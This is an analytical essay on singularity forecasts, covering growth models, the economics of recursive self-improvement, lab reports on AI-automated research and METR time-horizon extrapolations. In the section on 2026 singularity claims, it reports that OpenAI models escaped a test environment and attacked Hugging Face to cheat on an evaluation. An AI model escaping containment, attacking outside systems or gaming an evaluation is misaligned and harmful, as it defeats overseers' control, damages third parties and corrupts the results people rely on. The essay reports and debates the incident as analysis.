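Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, had compiled the milestones in Kurzweil's list and drew the opposite conclusion from them. In articles such as *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that natural growth always meets a limit, and that what looks like an explosion is the first half of an S-curve. The usual equation is

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/L),

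where L is the ceiling. When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its maximum rate, so the curve looks exponential. Halfway up, the rate has fallen by half. Modis concluded that people were already living through the period of fastest change.

Modis is surely right that growth has limits, but it doesn't follow that we know where they are. Two S-curves whose ceilings differ a thousandfold are nearly identical while both are far below their ceilings, so a forecaster can't tell from early data which one to expect. Modis's own estimate relies on the same subjective list of milestones as Korotayev's. World population is better evidence for his view, since it now seems to be following an S-curve. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

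William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that would appear in economic data well before a singularity. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, argues that growth takes off if computers and other capital can easily replace labor. Investment then raises output, which pays for more investment, and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. If this were under way, productivity and wages should be growing ever faster, and capital's share of income should be rising.

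Five of Nordhaus's seven tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, had been weak instead of accelerating, as *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018) also reports. In the two positive tests, capital's share of income had risen, and computers and software had become a larger part of all capital. Both trends were so slow that extending them forward put the singularity about a century away. Nordhaus's data show that several decades of rapidly improving computers had not set off the process, but they predate generative AI and so can't show what it will do.

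Newer American figures look much the same. From 2002 to 2024, annual economic growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

### Why cheaper computing need not raise growth

One solution to the puzzle is that computing can improve enormously without becoming a larger part of the economy. The Australian economist John Quiggin noticed this while waiting six weeks for Kurzweil's 2005 book to arrive by post. He could download many books in minutes, but shipping one across the Pacific took about as long as it would have by steamship in his great-grandfather's time.

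Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and a growing part of the economy improves at the pace of Moore's law. If it is below one, they spend less, and computing, the fastest-improving industry, becomes a smaller part of the economy.

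Suppose computing is 5% of the economy and its productivity grows by 50% a year, which adds 2.5 percentage points to economic growth. After ten years computing is 58 times cheaper. If spending on everything else stays constant, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand | Spending on computing after ten years | Computing's share of the economy | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | An eighth of the original | 0.7% | 0.3 points |
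| 1 | Unchanged | 5% | 2.5 points |
| 1.5 | 7.6 times the original | 29% | 14 points |

Technical progress is the same in all three rows, so a forecaster who knew the exact future price of computing still could not tell whether growth was about to slow or accelerate sharply.

For decades the elasticity has been close to one, and the share of information technology in the economy has stayed roughly constant. Quiggin (2026) reposted his argument in November and asked whether demand will grow fast enough to pay for the data centers now under construction. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged, but added that nobody can be sure. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, argues more broadly that growth comes from satisfying people's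 needs and wants, while most economic studies of AI cover only how much more it will let people produce.

Past elasticities may be a poor guide to demand for computing if AI can do most jobs. People buy a limited amount of spreadsheet software, but they spend a large part of their income on other people's work. If AI could supply care, construction and legal advice, demand for computing would include demand for these services.

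### Could AI restore the feedback?

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, accepts that the old acceleration ended and explains how it might resume. In Kremer's loop, people produce ideas, ideas produce wealth, and wealth supports more people. The last step stopped working around 1960, when richer societies began having fewer children. If AI systems can do research, wealth can buy more researchers directly, and the loop resumes without any change in the birth rate.

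Whether the repaired loop would explode depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. A simpler form of Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms covers technology as a whole, where A is its level, R the number of researchers, and φ a measure of how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery:

dA/dt = c × R × A^φ.

Suppose that AI researchers are bought from the economy's output and that their number rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

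dA/dt = c × A^(1+φ),

which is the hyperbolic equation again, with φ in the place of b. Growth heads for infinity if φ is above zero and is slower than exponential if it is below.

Estimates of φ differ widely between chips and the whole economy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled about four times while chip density doubled some twenty times, which makes φ about 0.8 for chips. For the whole economy, they found that research productivity had fallen much faster relative to the progress achieved, which puts φ well below zero. But AI researchers would get cheaper as technology improved, so their number might grow faster than A, and an explosion could then happen even if φ were somewhat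 below zero.

Alexander's reply is coherent, but it gives up the main attraction of this method, which was that the old curves produced a date from historical data alone. The repaired loop begins only when AI can replace researchers, and that moment cannot be predicted from data on medieval populations or Roman output. Dates such as 2027, 2029 and 2047 also do not provide independent support for Kurzweil's 2045, because they all extend an acceleration that stopped more than half a century ago.

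AI would also have to speed up much besides research. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to grow explosively, yet consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Anthropic has published scenarios for growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, and calls only the last one "extreme".

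Growth of 5% would be a large change for a rich country, but it would not by itself mean that hyperbolic growth had returned. If b is 1, an economy growing by 5% a year today should be growing by almost 7% in five years and 10% in ten. If it is still growing by 5% after ten years, its growth is exponential, and extrapolating it gives no date for a singularity.

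## From human-level AI to a singularity

In Alexander's repaired loop, the whole economy has to produce the wealth that buys more AI researchers. Good's intelligence explosion needs a much smaller loop, in which machines improve the design of machines. If that loop is strong enough, a singularity could follow human-level AI within months or a few years, even if most of the economy has hardly changed. The sixteen years Kurzweil allows, from 2029 to 2045, might be too short if the loop is weak.

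### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an explosion "will clearly occur" once people have a machine good enough to design a better one. In 1965 he replaced "clearly" with "unquestionably". His two premises in 1965 were that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of those activities.

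Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, but an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion also requires improvements to keep coming at least as easily as before, which Good did not argue would happen.

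Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, single out the word "unquestionably" for this reason. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists. They separate three possible events that people often confuse. In the first, AI becomes able to do research as well as people at the same cost. In the second, which they call self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up with no further growth in staff or computing power. In the third, AI capabilities approach infinity at a finite date. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the third, a stricter sense than most writers use. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, and any acceleration can stop.

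Good's argument also starts from a machine well above human level. A machine that only equals a good engineer does the work of one engineer, but its owner can copy it. If one human-level AI researcher needed 10^15 operations per second, the largest data center of late 2026 could perform enough operations to run about a million of them, though perhaps it would not have enough memory. Whether human-level AI would set off the explosion therefore depends on what a very large number of ordinary researchers could achieve.

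### Returns to research effort

The usual measure of the missing premise is *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Past effort totals 100 researcher-years, and the chips run 100 AI researchers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the number of researchers changes only when cumulative effort doubles.

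- **If r is 2,** the first doubling of effort takes a year. Efficiency doubles twice, so the chips now run 400 researchers. The next doubling needs 200 researcher-years, which takes them six months. The one after that needs 400 researcher-years, but there are now 1,600 researchers, so it takes three months.
- **If r is 0.5,** the first doubling again takes a year, but efficiency rises only 1.41-fold, so the chips run 141 researchers. They need seventeen months for the next 200 researcher-years. The following doubling takes two years.

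If r is 2, growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after two years. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes a year. If r is 0.5, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, r is λ/β.

Either Good's short gap or Kurzweil's long one could follow human-level AI, depending on r. Even a high r would not last forever, because software can't get unlimited work out of a fixed number of chips. Yudkowsky framed the same question as one of returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and called it an open problem.

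Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill described three feedback loops in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build and run more chip factories with the help of robots. The software loop can run on chips that already exist, so it could start first and move fastest.

In related work for Forethought that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a central guess of about 1.2. They then simulated what would follow and estimated a chance of about 60% that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These results depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, an input they took mostly from interviews and called especially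 speculative.

A central guess of 1.2 slightly favors acceleration. But the range includes both small examples above, so it is quite uncertain whether fully automated research would accelerate or fade.

### Experiments need computing power too

Researchers test ideas for improving AI by training models, so a million AI systems doing this research with the same number of chips as before would spend much of their time waiting for results. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, and most of the rest went into experiments and other development.

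A shortage of experiments would weaken the loop less if extra thinking could replace them. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics: if a company spends its money well, an input's share of costs equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If that share applies to research as a whole and stays the same as AI researchers multiply, doubling their number without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%. For the loop to sustain itself, r would then have to exceed 3, which is close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

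A reasonable reply is that better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments, and that skilled researchers waste fewer of them. But this helps only if small experiments are informative. If ideas have to be tested at the scale of the newest models, a more efficient algorithm improves the model without reducing the computing power needed for the test. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear which is true. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate from changes in relative prices how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. A laboratory could find out by randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, though that would be expensive.

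A related problem is that some algorithms work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for training at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An appendix to the economists' paper shows what this could mean in an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms, *T* training compute and *C* capability, with

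C = min(A, T) × T.

If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further does not raise C until somebody builds more hardware. Researchers may also have found algorithms suited to large models because their computing budgets kept growing. With a fixed budget, they might look for other kinds, and the past pattern would be a poor guide.

AI may also help with some parts of the work much more than others. If two stages of training each use 50 units of computing and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of what it needs now, the total falls from 100 to 50.5, which makes training slightly less than twice as efficient. Further gains in that stage could save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

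A spurt could also be narrow. AI systems might get much better at tasks that a program can check, such as making code faster, but improve only slowly at judgment and other skills that matter to most employers. Algorithms could then improve faster every month without any comparable change in the economy. This would fit part of Good's argument but probably not Vinge's description of a new reality.

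Revenue from better models can relieve the shortage of computing, but only as fast as companies can build, and local opposition can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues report that The Economist counted at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the necessary records but also have a commercial interest in how people interpret them.

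In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

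Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Anthropic based the figures on internal documents such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

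In the index, "leads" describes how a task gets done, not who decides what to work on, and the index doesn't measure speed. If 26% of working hours were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with other tasks, so the true gain could be larger, but the slowest steps would still limit it. According to The Decoder, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

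Anthropic's judgment of the overall pace is more modest than the index suggests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), citing the company's August risk report, says AI had significantly sped up research there but had not yet doubled its pace.

Other measurements look more dramatic, partly because they cover narrower tasks:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Engineers' estimates of their own speed-up from Claude | About fourfold |
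| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About eightfold |
| Speeding up a program that trains models | Mythos Preview about 52-fold, a skilled person about fourfold |
| Choosing the better next step in research | Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025 |
| Gap closed on an open-ended AI safety problem | Claude agents 97%, two researchers in about a week 23% |

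On the safety problem, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, which can be the hardest part of research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because a company can produce eight times as much code without learning eight times as fast.

Surveys of staff are no more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

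In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI made the broader claim that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Such a system speeds up research but is far from the independent designer that Good had in mind.

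OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is better evidence than an opinion survey, since the company gave up other uses of scarce chips, but the published figure omits the starting share. Growth from 0.1% to 10% would be much more significant than growth from 0.001% to 0.1%.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

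Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine such figures into a test. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. In their model the loop sustains itself if

r × (% more research effort per ECI point) ÷ (% better algorithms needed per ECI point) > 1.

They estimate r at about 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research staff and chips also grew about threefold. Based on the past relation between compute and ECI scores, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point gained raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

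Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported was real, and there was no speed-up at the start of that period, each point added about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% per point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger, and they stress that the calculation is rough.

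The result depends heavily on the estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since estimated tenfold growth for all stages together. If staff and chips still grow threefold, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed.

But the 9% is probably too high. Anthropic's August report put the overall speed-up at less than twofold, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4.4% a point. That is below both thresholds, so "not yet" looks like the right answer for the period as a whole. The answer is less certain for the latest models. If all of a twofold gain had come from the last five points, each would have added about 15%, which is the stricter threshold. The laboratories could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend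 on researchers, experiments and AI labor, and how the pace of their research changes with each new model.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026, several of the most prominent people in AI described the singularity as if it had started or nearly had. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Altman said much the same on a podcast three days later. On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting that the singularity was here.

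Musk did not define the word. Fortune (2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. One was an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity," which answers both Musk and Altman.

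Altman's version is closest to Good's loop. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains his remark as a claim that the technology can now improve itself, though he doesn't define the singularity in the words quoted. In his more careful June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code without help.

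Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. He pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This objection is strong if "singularity" is used in Good's sense, because an intelligence explosion can hardly be under way while people still do most of the designing.

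Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that "everything still seems the same as before" to someone who crosses the point of no return. If so, how ordinary or extraordinary the present feels is not evidence for or against Altman's view. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because today's systems don't keep learning as they work. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes the same objection.

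The lack of continual learning may not be a decisive obstacle. Shivam reports that Anthropic released a new leading model about every 60 days in 2026. If each model helps to produce the next, the series can improve even though no single model learns after its release. But people still have to run that process, and the delay between models limits its speed.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the usual definitions and found that none applied. People had not merged with machines, and the future had not become unforeseeable. Good's definition requires a machine that can do what the best people can, but by Marcus's count AI could manage no more than two of the ten such achievements he had listed for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He also rejected the idea that AI was beyond human control, since people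 could still switch it off and OpenAI's own staff had started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and thought the attack showed AI had already "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge disagreed, because the models had pursued the score they were given rather than a goal they had chosen themselves. Marcus and Ó hÉigeartaigh have the stronger case about the singularity. But an off switch protects people only if someone is willing to use it. More than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement in July asking governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

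The most careful case is Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He quoted Vinge and defined the singularity as a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely. He also said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

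These are real changes, and some would have seemed extraordinary in 2023. But the passage Clark quotes from Vinge begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and in most of Clark's examples AI is helping people or working on problems that people chose. He expects science in general to accelerate "in the coming years", so he is partly presenting a forecast as something that has already happened. In May he had given a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. So Clark also thought that the step Good considered decisive was still to come.

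Hassabis claimed less than the others, since "foothills" implies that the singularity hasn't arrived yet. He described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, and Marcus called his wording "safer". That wording fits a loop that is getting stronger but can't yet sustain itself. It would also fit a loop that never becomes self-sustaining, because nobody can be sure at this stage that a singularity will follow.

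## The dates now given, and the evidence for and against them

Most people who forecast human-level AI now measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend to the ability they care about, instead of starting from the brain or the price of hardware. This avoids two of the weakest steps in the older forecasts, estimating the brain's computation and assuming that software will follow hardware. But forecasters still have to decide which score counts as human-level AI, and that choice can move the date by years.

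### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters rely on METR's time horizon more than any other measure. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart of time horizons to Moore's law, because AI researchers and Wall Street investors both study the chart for signs of where the technology is heading.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. The original collection combined three sets, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set had 66 single-step jobs that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest set had research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR times skilled people on the tasks. Experts averaged 23 hours and 37 minutes to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, as Marcus notes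 in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

Each AI model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log2(h ÷ t))).

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.7, the model has about an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is about 15 minutes. It has about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

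*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of leading models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of 30 seconds. The horizon was four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

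### Extending the line to a month-long task

The crossing formula for hardware also works for horizons, with task length in place of computing speed:

date = start date + doubling time × log2(target length ÷ present horizon).

METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of 16 hours, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, a model will reach a month-long horizon in early 2028. Several 2026 estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months, which would bring the date forward to spring 2027.

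Requiring more reliable work or longer tasks moves the date at least as much. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The table starts from these two figures and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Task | Success rate | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
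| One month | 80% | Start of 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| One year | 50% | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One year | 80% | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Three years | 80% | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The dates for 50% success may be slightly too late, because 16 hours is a lower bound. Even so, the same model and method give dates five years apart, and a forecaster can't tell from METR's data which row to choose.

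The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower.

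By August the group was less confident in any such threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue it earns.

### Capability indices and exhausted tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one of them. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

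Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. That agrees with the faster estimates from METR's data, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures of ability accelerated around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers improve these models through reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

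AI systems took only months to do well on some tests that had looked very hard. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on a different setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. The foundation did not conclude that Astra was AGI.

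FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was solved almost as quickly. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%), and then solved the last. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported the result. Epoch AI had corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise from 5% to 100%.

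These results undermine any forecast that relied on such tests staying hard. But they don't establish when machines will match the human brain, because nobody has shown that a system that masters these tests can do the rest of a person's intellectual work.

### Why several forecasters moved to 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast years earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

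Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models had gained points on an internal version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

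METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. Since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of this by November.

They then extended the new data in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

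The February date deserves the least weight. The model behind it gave the observed result a very low probability, so the model was probably wrong about something, and keeping only the runs that match the result doesn't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. Most of the other extrapolations also use figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

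Outsiders can't check the report properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also has other possible explanations. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR did consider computing power, and Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled it out as the cause.

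The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, barring a slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who worry about extreme risks commonly think those risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

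### Current forecasts and the events they date

Three surveys and forecasting platforms cover a wider range of people than the AI Futures Project does.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. For "weakly general AI", one system has to pass tests that include a text conversation, school mathematics and an old video game. The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder and include assembling a model car, so the system needs to control a robot.

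The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results for two similar events: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and machines that can do every occupation.

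| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI, target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
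| Kurzweil | Machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

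Much of the spread in dates comes from forecasting different events. OpenAI could reach its target with a system that can't assemble a model car, and the Metaculus forecasters' dates for their two questions are four years apart.

The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the events are nearly the same. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed expected the first in 2047 and the second 69 years later, in 2116. People apparently picture something much harder when they think about a whole job. Either date could honestly be reported as the year AI researchers expect human-level machines, so neither deserves much trust.

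The medians of 2047 and 2050 also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

But differing definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. AI that can automate all white-collar work is very close to the institute's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues also require it to outperform top experts. They still give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the median date from the institute's experts is more than twenty years later. The institute's survey came before METR's report, and agreement among panelists might lag behind the technology by a few years. Most of the gap is still a real disagreement about whether the recent trends will continue and whether they cover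 the abilities that matter.

### Test scores and real work

Naam's main objection is that models do much worse on real research than on METR's tests. Using Google and OpenAI's published figures, he estimates that AI systems can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's tests are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

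A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, the gap would delay the dates by 20 months at one doubling every four months, or by almost three years at one every seven. Naam doubts that real work follows the trend, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

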